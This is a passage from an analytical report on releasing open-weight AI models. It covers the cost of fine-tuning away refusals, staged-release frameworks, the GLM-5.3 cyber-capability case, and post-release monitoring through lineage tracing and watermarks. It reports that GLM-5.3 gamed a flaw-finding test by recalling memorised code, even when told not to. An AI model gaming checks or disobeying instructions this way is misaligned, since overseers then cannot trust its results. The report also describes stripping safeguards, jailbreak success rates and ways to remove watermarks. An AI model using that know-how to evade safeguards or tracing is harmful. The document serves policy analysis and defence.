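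Casper and colleagues note that an attacker might complete thousands of training steps in minutes for tens of dollars. A rough calculation supports this. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Training a model with seven billion weights on 300 million tokens therefore takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. A modern chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about nine hours, which costs about $26 at $3 an hour. Sixty chips would finish in about nine minutes for the same price.

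Larger models cost more to change, though not in proportion to their total size. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling uses only 41 billion of its 975 billion weights for any one token. By the same calculation, the training would take about 51 chip-hours and cost about $150. A real attack would probably cost several times more, because training such a large model is less efficient. The attacker also needs enough chips to hold the model, and just running the uncompressed version takes 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips or eight newer ones.

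*Kimi K2.5*, an automatically written summary of an evaluation of the Moonshot AI model of that name, reports that one tester reduced the model's refusals of dangerous requests from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. The model kept its main abilities. Researchers at Brown University, Imperial College London and other institutions carried out the evaluation.

These sums deter few people who have the skill to do the work. Zhang's hypothetical criminal group has up to $1 million, so the $26 attack would have to cost nearly 40,000 times as much to use up that budget. Even the graduate student with less than $1,000 could afford it, and the expense would be negligible for a state.

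Lack of skill keeps more people from modifying a model than cost does, but they can still use a modified version once someone shares it. If one person spends $500 to remove a model's refusals and 1,000 others download the new version, the cost averages about 50 cents per user. Developers should expect versions without refusals to appear soon after any popular release.

Filtering may hold up better on this point. To restore what a filter removed, someone has to find and prepare the missing texts, which takes knowledge of both the subject and machine learning. Far fewer people have a reason to do that and publish the result, and those who want a weapon might prefer to keep quiet. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear how much of an obstacle the need for training data is. It could be a large one for a novice, even though the computing costs almost nothing. A trained virologist would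 have less trouble, and METR's well-meaning start-up might restore the missing knowledge and publish the model, so that others would not have to do the work themselves.

### Losing safeguards by accident

Experiments cited by Casper and colleagues confirm that fine-tuning on harmless data, one of the accidents in Z.ai's framework, can make models behave harmfully. A company might train a model on its customer service records, find that it answers customers better, and never check whether it still refuses dangerous requests. Thinking Machines mentions research suggesting that refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of a model's answer, so later training for an unrelated purpose may easily disturb it.

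Training a model to have one narrow fault can affect its behaviour much more widely. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. A business is unlikely to do this on purpose, but it could train a model on its own old code without realising that the code is full of security flaws.

People who change a model for harmless reasons can still give it dangerous skills or remove its safeguards. Wallace and colleagues point out that training a model for general science or for defending computer networks may also make it better at causing harm. Compressing a model can weaken its safeguards too, and many people do it simply to run the model on cheaper machines.

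External safeguards are much more useful here than against an attacker, who would just switch them off. The Inkling model card recommends adding programs that block harmful requests and answers, and advises companies to run their own safety tests for their intended language and users. AISI also considers these tools useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse.

Before release, a developer could also test whether fine-tuning for everyday uses accidentally weakens the model's refusals. It could fine-tune the model on a few ordinary datasets, such as legal documents or medical notes, and then measure refusals again. This would cost far less than imitating a criminal group and would require no dangerous training material. If refusals fell sharply, the developer could try to make them more resistant to fine-tuning or warn users which kinds of training weaken them. It could also publish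 the test questions so that companies adapting the model could check their own versions.

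## How should a developer decide whether and how to release?

After testing its model, including versions with the refusals removed, a developer must use the results to decide whether and how to release it. Tse and colleagues propose a way to do this for open-weight models in the framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026. The developer estimates how much risk a release would expose people to and compares this exposure with society's resilience. Exposure depends on the factors in the top three rows of the table below. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

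| Dimension | What it covers | Example for a model that is good at hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and what rules and oversight apply there | Anyone can run it at home with nobody watching |
| Threat sources | Whoever or whatever could set off harm, including careless users and faults in the model | Ransomware gangs, or a company that gives the model too much access to its own network |
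| Enabling capability | What the model can do without safeguards, after a well-resourced actor has retrained it | Turning a known flaw into a working attack |
| Societal resilience | How well a society can withstand harm and recover from it | How quickly hospitals install security updates and restore files from backups |

A release crosses the threshold when exposure outpaces what resilience can absorb. The same model can therefore be too dangerous to publish in March and acceptable in September, if software companies have fixed the flaws it could exploit. The developer then places the release in one of three zones:

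| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that other people strip of safeguards or retrain for harm | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of problems |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures | Restricts access or widens it in stages |
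| Red | The model crosses a red line, meaning an outcome that the developer has ruled out in advance | Suspends or postpones the release and reassesses |

The red lines come from a companion framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab. They cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. If a developer discovers after publishing a model that the model belongs in the red zone, the developer has to rely on other people's defences.

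The provider of a closed model can manage a yellow rating for years because it keeps control of its service, but for an open model, the yellow zone is useful mainly before publication.

### Judgement without a number

Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of the four dimensions, with no formula for combining them and no score at which a model changes zone. A formula could easily give false precision, given how little anyone knows about the number of attackers or the damage they would do. But without one, two developers could look at the same test results, place the model in different zones, and both claim to have followed the method. A developer under commercial pressure can also persuade itself that society is resilient enough. One remedy would be to write down before testing which results would delay the release, as Amazon's researchers did when they defined material uplift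 in advance.

It is also unclear whose resilience counts. Tse and colleagues refer to the "receiving society", but published weights reach every society at once. A large bank may patch its systems within days, while a rural clinic runs software that nobody has updated for years. A developer that uses the least resilient society as its standard may never be able to publish a capable model, but one that uses its own country exposes people elsewhere to a risk it has not assessed.

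Tse and colleagues base the amount of testing a release needs on how the model compares with the best closed models. Models that exceed them should get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. Models level with them need standard tests, and models well below them need only light ones. This saves effort on harmless releases. But the strictest tier might never apply to open models, which AISI found still trail closed ones on hacking. The level below which a model gets only light testing also rises as closed models improve. A model that would have caused alarm in 2025 could count as "well below" the closed frontier in 2027 and still be able to shut down a hospital. The red lines ought to catch such a model because they are defined by outcomes, not by comparison with other models.

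### Why the threshold is lower for open models

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. A closed provider can filter out some attackers, but a developer who publishes weights can't exclude anyone, from ordinary users to states. People may also run the model in places with no oversight, and the strongest attackers can retrain it.

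Suppose, for illustration, that a closed model would raise the success rate of attackers who get its help by ten percentage points, but the provider's controls stop four out of five attackers from getting help. Out of 100 attackers, 20 get help, which leads to two extra successes. An open model without working controls helps all 100, so raising their success rate by just two points also leads to two extra successes. In this case, the threshold for the open model should be a fifth as high as for the closed one.

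If the closed provider's controls stop only 20 of the 100 attackers, the other 80 get help and there are eight extra successes. An open model would do as much harm if it raised the success rate by eight points, so the two thresholds would be close together. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes that closed companies' controls work. The novices in the biology trial described earlier mostly had no difficulty with closed models' safeguards, which suggests that the assumption sometimes fails.

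Tse and colleagues suggest that the capability threshold for open models could also rise over time, because outsiders who study published models may find threats that a closed company would miss. That seems reasonable for flaws that someone can fix, but outside study helps less with an ability that works as intended, such as writing attacks.

### What the options between open and closed achieve

A developer that is unsure about publishing has several intermediate options, which differ in what the developer can learn from them and how long their protection lasts.

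| Option | What the developer can learn | What it prevents | How long the protection lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners use the model on the developer's machines | Dangerous abilities and faults that its own staff missed | Use by anyone outside the group | Until access widens |
| Vetted researchers examine the weights | Why safeguards fail, and what retraining could add | Use by the public | Until access widens or someone leaks a copy |
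| The public uses a hosted version | What people ask for and how they try to misuse it | Unmonitored use, and repeated use by people the provider has banned | Until the weights are public |
| Customers fine-tune a hosted version | What people want to turn the model into | Retraining that the provider cannot see | Until the weights are public |
| Approved users download the weights | Who holds a copy | Casual downloads by strangers | Until one user shares the files |
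| The developer announces the model but delays the weights | Whatever tests during the delay reveal | Private use by anyone | Until the announced date |

Thinking Machines, the American company behind the Inkling models, has a policy built around such stages. The company considers whether the model is safe and whether the surrounding "ecosystem" is ready, two questions that roughly correspond to exposure and resilience in Tse and colleagues' method. At each stage, it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

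A staged release begins with defenders, who can use a hosted version to find and fix weaknesses before the public gets the model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model to build their own tools. Thinking Machines notes that the winners of the US government's AI Cyber Challenge fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Vetted safety researchers would get access to the model's internals, since much of what researchers know about how easily refusals fail comes from studying open weights directly. The general public would get monitored access before anyone could download the model.

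Monitored access probably leads developers to underestimate misuse after the weights are released. Someone planning a serious crime has a good reason to avoid a service that keeps records, especially if the developer has said that the weights are coming soon. A month of monitoring may therefore reveal much more about curious teenagers than about ransomware gangs. It can still show which safeguards fail under ordinary use, so the developer can fix them before release.

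Hosted fine-tuning gives users much of the freedom that attracts them to open weights. A company can train the model on its own data while the provider watches for abuse and can cut off the company's access. Thinking Machines acknowledges that this is riskier than only letting people send the model questions. It sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in recommending this stage, although its reasoning seems sound.

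A gated download offers limited protection because any recipient can leak the weights. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after the company began offering the weights to approved researchers. A small group of recipients with signed agreements is less likely to leak a model than thousands of people who filled in a form, but any leak is as permanent as a deliberate release.

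Each stage also creates a new risk because it gives more people access. Thinking Machines wants the stages to move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. A year of careful testing would be of limited use if competitors released stronger models in the meantime. Tse and colleagues add that when a developer changes how it releases a model, it should retest whatever the change affects. A model that passed its tests as a hosted service needs testing again before its weights are released, because the service's filters will no longer be there.

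#### What would stop a release?

Thinking Machines could keep a model at the hosted stage, rather than publish it, for as long as the evidence is too weak. The company has not yet settled what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, what would pause progress, or how to measure whether society is ready, but it plans to publish more on these points. Tse and colleagues go further by defining a zone in which release stops. Under either policy, though, an outsider could not predict the decision from test results.

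The policies also cover different dangers. Tse and colleagues exclude loss of control from the risks they associate with open release because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Thinking Machines had Apollo Research test Inkling for scheming and sabotage before release. It also had FAR.AI test for dangerous knowledge and hacking, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for how the model treats vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide.

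Based on these tests and its own, Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond existing open models, and published its weights. It also considered whether features such as handling images and sound might make harmful abilities easier to use. This was a relatively easy case because Inkling was not among the most capable models, and Z.ai has already faced a harder one. Thinking Machines expects to change its approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

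### The release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company wanted time to test and strengthen its controls because it considered the model very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai had deliberately trained this ability by having the model practise hacking tasks. That training decision may have affected the risk more than any of the company's release decisions in August.

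Z.ai published scores beside those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use. Baptista and Chen reported them for a news agency:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding security flaws in code and confirming that they are real | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-writing tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
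| Attack-writing tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. With four more hours, GLM-5.3 completed 25 more tasks, while Mythos 5 completed 66 more. A patient attacker would therefore have gained more from Mythos 5, the closed model, if Anthropic had given them access.

Exploiting a flaw is closer to actual harm than discovering one, because attackers need a working attack to break in. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that what most concerned Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, was its ability to turn flaws into small footholds and combine these into a complete attack. This ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for withholding the model from general release.

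The most relevant baseline for Z.ai's decision was Kimi K3, whose weights had been public since July. CAISI measured it at 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of Z.ai's own GLM-5.2. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, about 22 percentage points higher than Kimi K3. The gap is approximate because CAISI and Z.ai may have given the models different tools or numbers of attempts. Still, it is so large that Z.ai could not easily have argued, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling, that its model added nothing material.

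*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that after the two weeks, Z.ai published all 320 billion weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. At one byte per weight, the model would fit on eight of the chips discussed earlier, with memory to spare. Renting them at $3 an hour each would cost $24 an hour, which would stop few organised attackers.

#### What others found

On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, published their results on 29 September. In their tests, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. A difference of six could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3 scored lower than Mythos 5 in Z.ai's comparison on ExploitBench, but that is compatible with this result because Mythos 5 is stronger than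 Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so attackers could download a similar model less than five months later.

The attacks were also cheap. Anthropic found that Flash, a smaller variant of GLM-5.3, could assemble a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. This figure comes from Le Fil IA (2026), a French news site that used AI to summarise an article in The Decoder. Even the poorest attacker in Zhang's scheme, with less than $1,000, could afford dozens of such attempts.

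Japan's AI Safety Institute found a similar trend. Its 30 October evaluation found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attacks as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Irregular, a security research company, tested whether the published GLM-5.3 model could carry out attacks with many dependent steps. The model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In the successful attempts, GLM-5.3 broke into one application, used it to reach internal services, and coordinated across several machines to extract the target data. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December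 2025.

High scores for finding flaws in familiar code may overstate how well a model would do on private software it has never seen. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had recalled the original code from memory, as closed models also do. Comparing the two versions could reveal the planted flaw without much analysis. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. The results on multi-step attacks are less affected, since the model had to move through a working network.

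#### What happened to the safeguards

Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor its model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the trained refusals carry over to downloaded copies.

GLM-5.3's refusals did little to block harmful requests. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The model also refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios, which involved attacking networks. Z.ai had some warning of this problem, since CAISI had said in July that the previous model's performance on safeguards and security was mixed.

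Anthropic's comparison with Claude shows a difference in what an unskilled user can get from each company. But the figure of 64% to 100% matters less for a downloaded model than it seems, because Le Fil IA reports that unrestricted versions were circulating by the end of September. Stronger refusals would have delayed some novices for a few days or weeks, but they could not have made GLM-5.3 as hard to misuse as a closed model with working controls.

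Z.ai also planned to keep the most sensitive hacking functions for vetted partners and verified users, which KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* describes as a "trusted access" programme. This could work while Z.ai hosted the only copies. Irregular ran its tests on the officially released weights, so the version everyone received had strong attacking ability. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

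#### Which zone did GLM-5.3 belong in?

Tse and colleagues give the GLM-5.3 release as an example of staged access but do not assign the model to a zone. Their definitions make the release decision hard to justify. Full publication belongs in the green zone, where the risk must be acceptable even from uncensored and maliciously retrained versions. The early release to partners suggests that Z.ai considered the model yellow on 14 August. For the model to become green two weeks later, either its exposure had to fall or society had to become more resilient.

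Exposure probably changed little. The range of possible attackers was the same as before, and better refusals would not have reduced exposure much, because the method measures capability by what a well-resourced actor can extract from the weights. Resilience may have increased a little as partners reported flaws and software makers fixed them. Tests during the delay could have given Z.ai a good reason to proceed by showing that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, but CAISI and Anthropic both found strong attacking ability afterwards.

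The distinction between yellow and green would mean very little if a developer could publish any yellow model after waiting a little. Yet this would follow from accepting Z.ai's possible, and reasonable, reply that the yellow zone lists staged release as an option and that a release ending in full publication is still staged.

#### What each company stands to gain

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it benefits if customers and governments see open models as dangerous. Its report also supports its decision to restrict Mythos. Z.ai benefits if people see GLM-5.3 as both powerful and responsibly released. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 2,000% between its January listing and late June, according to KrASIA, as GLM-5.2 attracted attention. They fell 3.6% on the day it announced GLM-5.3, so investors did not immediately reward either the scores or the delay.

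A researcher at Concordia AI praised the delay at the time as the first they knew of that a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified on safety grounds. Three months later, Concordia AI and Z.ai jointly published their framework. Its passage on GLM-5.3 cites only Z.ai's own announcement, although Anthropic's criticism had been public for more than a month. CAISI is not neutral either, because it belongs to a government that regards China as a rival.

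These interests don't cast much doubt on GLM-5.3's ability, because the companies largely agree that it is strong. Z.ai advertised that strength, Anthropic warned about it, and the Japanese results also support it. There is more reason for caution about what each company says the strength implies, because both have money at stake in judgements about whether weak refusals greatly increase harm and whether two weeks of preparation were enough.

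#### Use by defenders and attackers

Alongside the model, Z.ai launched a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. The affected software includes parts of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers use, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 of the flaws carried medium to high risk. Z.ai's partners in this work included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and Chinese security companies such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The ledger is substantial evidence that the model can help defenders, although the count does not show how many of the flaws maintainers have fixed.

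Defenders also gained a cheaper tool. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai released OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities. In a test by the security company Semgrep, each real flaw cost $0.15 to find with GLM-5.3, compared with $1.04 with Claude Opus 4.8. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* gives the two models almost the same overall score, 23.8% and 23.6% respectively, on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. The older GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher, at 26.8%. GLM-5.3's improvement at writing attacks did not extend to finding flaws in this test, so defenders who only wanted a scanner got a lower price but no better results.

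Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. Lambert counts this against banning open models. It is some evidence that publishing a model this strong does not cause immediate disaster. But the weights had been public for less than six weeks, and investigators rarely learn which model an attacker used. Criminals may also need months to build a new tool into their work.

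### What could two weeks achieve?

Z.ai waited two weeks, which is enough time for partners to run tests, report the worst flaws and tell the developer about a serious problem it has overlooked. The developer can then still cancel the release, which is the most valuable thing about any delay. But two weeks is a short time for repairing software. Thinking Machines compares early access for defenders to responsible disclosure, in which researchers who find a flaw tell the software maker privately and give it time to fix the flaw, commonly 90 days, before they publish.

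After maintainers write a fix, people still have to install it. Suppose, for illustration, that maintainers need a week to write a fix and that half of the remaining vulnerable machines install it every 30 days. After a two-week delay, only about 15% of machines would have the fix when attackers got the model. Some of Z.ai's partners evidently began before the announcement, since the ledger already listed thousands of flaws that day, so owners of the affected software may have had longer than two weeks. But attackers can use the model to look for flaws that are not on the list, and they can study a published fix to learn where the old version was weak.

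Defenders with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had been able to search for flaws since April, so Z.ai's two-week delay extended their head start by only about a tenth. The delay may have mattered more to the Chinese companies that tested GLM-5.3, if they had no access to Mythos Preview.

A longer delay would have protected more people, but the benefit would have shrunk once a comparable model was available. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 82 days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It performed about as well as Mythos 5 on UK tests, so withholding GLM-5.3 from that day would have protected few people. In the invented example, about 82% of machines would have had the fix by then. Z.ai could not have known the date, and waiting nearly twelve weeks would have lost it customers while a competitor's weights were already available. An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous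 models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to concentrate on securing their systems. But that takes time, and a delay of a few months could provide some of it.

A developer could also tie publication to the repairs instead of a date. Z.ai might have promised to release the weights once maintainers had fixed, say, nine-tenths of the serious flaws on its ledger, or after 90 days if they were slow. Partners would have had a clear goal, and outsiders could have checked whether the company kept its word. The deadline would have stopped one neglected project from blocking the release forever, but it would have meant publishing while some serious flaws were unfixed.

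## What can be monitored after the weights are out?

Before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, it could ask its security partners what the model had done in their tests. It has no similar way to learn what the copies downloaded since then are doing. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, call monitoring after release "methodologically underdeveloped" and cite Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* as an example of a developer admitting this. They also cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), to support their point that there is no central point of observation.

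Monitoring can mean observing any of four things, and a good signal for one may be useless for another.

| What to observe | Main signals | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Where copies and derivatives go | Download counts, maps of public repositories, comparisons of weights | Copies that people share privately |
| What derivatives can do | Tests of popular versions | Versions nobody has published |
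| What people use them for | Hosting companies' records, watermarks in text, abuse of similar closed services | Use on private machines, unless the output turns up elsewhere |
| What harm results | Incident reports, police investigations, analysis of malware | Harm that nobody connects with a model |

Download counts are a poor measure of harm, since a million people may download a model and use it harmlessly, and most of the harm may come from one person using a version that nobody else has seen.

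### Counting and mapping copies

Download counts are easy to get but hard to interpret. One company may download a model once and serve it to a million customers, while an automated test system may download the same files every night. Hugging Face cannot count copies that people share through BitTorrent or on a hard drive. Still, if downloads of a version without refusals rise suddenly, a developer knows to test that version first.

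A gated download adds some information about who took a copy. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss open model, describes a download page that records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. But the model's Apache 2.0 licence lets recipients pass the weights on, so the record covers only people who used that page.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, mapped the public part of Hugging Face. They collected 2,142,823 model repositories in October 2025 and found 1,033,781 links between a model and one derived from it. They identified the links from tags, model cards (the descriptions uploaders write) and model names, such as those with suffixes marking compressed versions. To check the method, they had GPT-5 read a sample of 417 repositories. Measured against GPT-5's reading, about 94% of the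 links they reported were correct, and they found about 94% of the links that existed.

This check covers only how well the method reads what uploaders disclosed. Someone who strips a model's safeguards and reposts it under a new name without mentioning the original would leave no link to find.

### How use restrictions fade

Some developers publish weights under licences that forbid uses such as surveillance or writing malware. Xu and colleagues used their map to check whether those restrictions stay visible as people modify and republish the models. They followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models that carried such restrictions, up to ten steps away. The share of descendants that still showed any restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. At that rate, the share falls by about four-fifths in three steps.

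A fine-tuned model automatically keeps the original's abilities, but its licence terms are often missing because uploaders have to copy them by hand and many leave the field blank.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often an outsider could work out from public information which conditions applied to a model. They counted a model as undecidable if licence information was missing for it or an ancestor, or if it merged models with conflicting terms and did not explain the result. By the seventh step, only 9% of models were decidable. They call this the "governance horizon", the point where at least 80% of descendants can no longer be audited. Auditing often failed before that point. Only 38% of models were decidable after a single step, and the figure then hovered around half for the next few steps before falling again.

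For comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, a library of Python software packages. Licences there also became less restrictive over the first two steps but then roughly levelled off. Python packages list the other packages they need in machine-readable form, whereas a model's weights don't list the models they were derived from. The comparison is loose because the PyPI figures measure how strict the licences were, not whether anyone could determine them.

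In a simulation, making derivatives inherit their ancestors' licence terms did not change the seven-step horizon until the rule covered more than half of the models with missing information. Many of those models have no ancestor with a declared licence, so they have nothing to inherit. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence worked better. At 75% enforcement, it extended the horizon to about 20 steps on average, though the range was very wide.

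Xu and colleagues point out that a use restriction may still be legally binding after it disappears from a model card. However, many popular models never had use restrictions. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% of the top 500 models use permissive open-source licences, while 17.8% use custom licences that include a use policy. GLM-5.3, for example, has an MIT licence, which does not restrict use. Better licence records would mostly help companies that want to follow the rules but cannot tell what they are, because criminals such as ransomware gangs would ignore the licence anyway.

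### Working out a model's ancestry

When an uploader does not name the original model, researchers can sometimes identify it from the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative stays much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) measured the distance between the weights of every pair of models in a group and linked the closest pairs. To tell parent from child, they used changes in how often extreme values occur among the weights. An algorithm then chose the family tree that best fitted all the measurements.

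The order in which models were derived matters because faults pass from a model to those built on it. Suppose a security researcher finds a backdoor in a company's customer-service model. If the backdoor came from the base model, everyone who built on that base needs a warning, but if it entered during the company's own fine-tuning, only that company's customers need one.

Some models are available only through a hosted service, so outsiders cannot compare their weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing the lineage of such models, which works if the service reveals the probability the model assigns to a given text. Training a model on a set of examples raises the probability it assigns to them, and its descendants inherit the change. If someone trains a model on maths problems and then trains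 the result on translation, both later models assign a higher probability to the maths examples than the original did, but only the last one assigns a higher probability to the translation examples.

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 small family trees of seven or nine models each. Their main method picked the right parent 74% of the time when it used the actual training examples, and 56% of the time when it used similar examples that the models had not trained on. Guessing would be right about one time in six. The 56% average includes trees grown from an eight-billion-weight model, where the method was right only 23% of the time. An investigator who can get the weights should compare them, because doing so recovered every link in the test trees, though not which of the two linked models was the parent.

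Real collections are messier than these trees. Ogawa and colleagues assumed that they had every member of the family and knew every task used in training, and that nobody had merged two models. Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models, according to *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026). Casper and colleagues add that current methods handle distillation poorly because the distilled model may have a completely different structure. They also say that few researchers have tested these methods against people who deliberately hide a model's origin.

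Scale is also a problem. Comparing every pair among Hugging Face's two million repositories would take about 2.3 trillion comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive in a day. A platform could start by comparing each upload with a few hundred popular base models, which would take 600,000 comparisons a day for 2,000 uploads and 300 base models. This would miss the intermediate models between a base model and an upload, but it might catch many undeclared copies of a model that already worried the platform.

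### Recognising a model's text

A watermark in text is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can find. In a common scheme, a secret key and the preceding words select part of the model's vocabulary as a "green list" for each new token, and the software slightly favours words on that list. If the list always covers a quarter of the vocabulary, a 200-token passage written by a person should contain about 50 green tokens. The chance of such a passage containing 80 or more is less than one in 100,000.

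A closed provider can apply the pattern as the model generates text. Someone running an open-weight model controls the software that generates the text and can leave that step out, so researchers have tried to build the pattern into the weights.

*MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) makes small random changes, known only to the developer, to some of the weights. It then trains the model further, rewarding text that carries a stronger watermark signal and penalising a loss of quality. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) alters only the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. Scharff and colleagues train a model to imitate a watermarked one.

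The table shows the share of watermarked text that each detector recognised after someone had changed the model. Each detector was set to wrongly flag 1% of text without a watermark.

| Study | Change to the model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakshi and colleagues | Compressed | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Bakshi and colleagues | Fine-tuned to follow instructions, then tested on news text | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
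| Scharff and colleagues | Fine-tuned on one subject, then tested on that subject | About 98% | 15–25% |
| Scharff and colleagues | Fine-tuned on one subject, then tested on others | About 98% | 28–40% |

Bakshi and colleagues found that watermark detection still worked very well after fine-tuning, except on the kind of text the model was fine-tuned to write. On answers to instructions, which is what most people use a chatbot for, detection was only about 70%. Scharff and colleagues also found the watermark weakest in text on the subject of the new training. A criminal who fine-tunes a model to write scam emails would probably weaken the watermark most in those emails.

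Compression seems to do less damage. Bakshi and colleagues found that it barely affected any of the four methods they tried, including the one MarkTune builds on. Zhao and colleagues report that MarkTune's watermark also remained detectable after compression, deletion of some of the weights, and one kind of merging. Results from different teams are hard to compare because, as Casper and colleagues note, the field has no standard test of durability. The largest model any of the three teams watermarked had about 14 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

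Merging a watermarked model with another can unintentionally remove the watermark. Scharff and colleagues made watermarks more resistant to merging by simulating it during training. At each step, they blended the watermarked model with the unmarked original and adjusted the weights so that the blend also carried the watermark. With one common merging method, this raised detection after merging by an average of 25 percentage points. The result suggests that developers can prepare a watermark for changes they expect, though an attacker can choose a different change.

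Attackers can also remove the pattern on purpose. Bakshi and colleagues found that sixty million tokens of further training weakened every watermark they tested on a seven-billion-weight model. That much training costs about $5 at $3 per chip-hour. It is even easier to have another program reword the text. Zhao and colleagues' detector identified 85% of lightly reworded passages from one model but only 25% of heavily reworded ones.

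False alarms limit what anyone can do with a positive result. Suppose a social network checks a million posts, of which 10,000 came from the watermarked model. A detector that recognises 75% of these finds 7,500, but with a 1% false-alarm rate it also flags 9,900 posts that did not come from the model, so more than half the flags are wrong. A stricter setting with one false alarm in a thousand would cut the mistakes to 990 but miss more posts from modified models. Social media posts are also often much shorter than the 200-token passages in these tests, which gives the detector less text to analyse.

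OpenStamp also requires the developer to keep the original weights secret, because its detector compares how probable a text is under the watermarked model and under the original. It therefore cannot help with models whose unmarked weights are already public.

A developer can instead mark the model itself, for example by training it to give a peculiar answer to a secret phrase. It could then type the phrase into a hosted service to check whether its model is running there. Casper and colleagues report that some marks of this kind resist removal well but can fail against distillation or a combination of changes. They found no mention of provenance methods in the reports on ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025, or on several popular image and video generators, though some developers may use such methods without saying so. AISI compares these methods to fingerprints in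 a criminal investigation, which are useful even though people can avoid leaving them. It thinks the main obstacle to adoption is building the methods into the sites that distribute models.

### Testing derivatives

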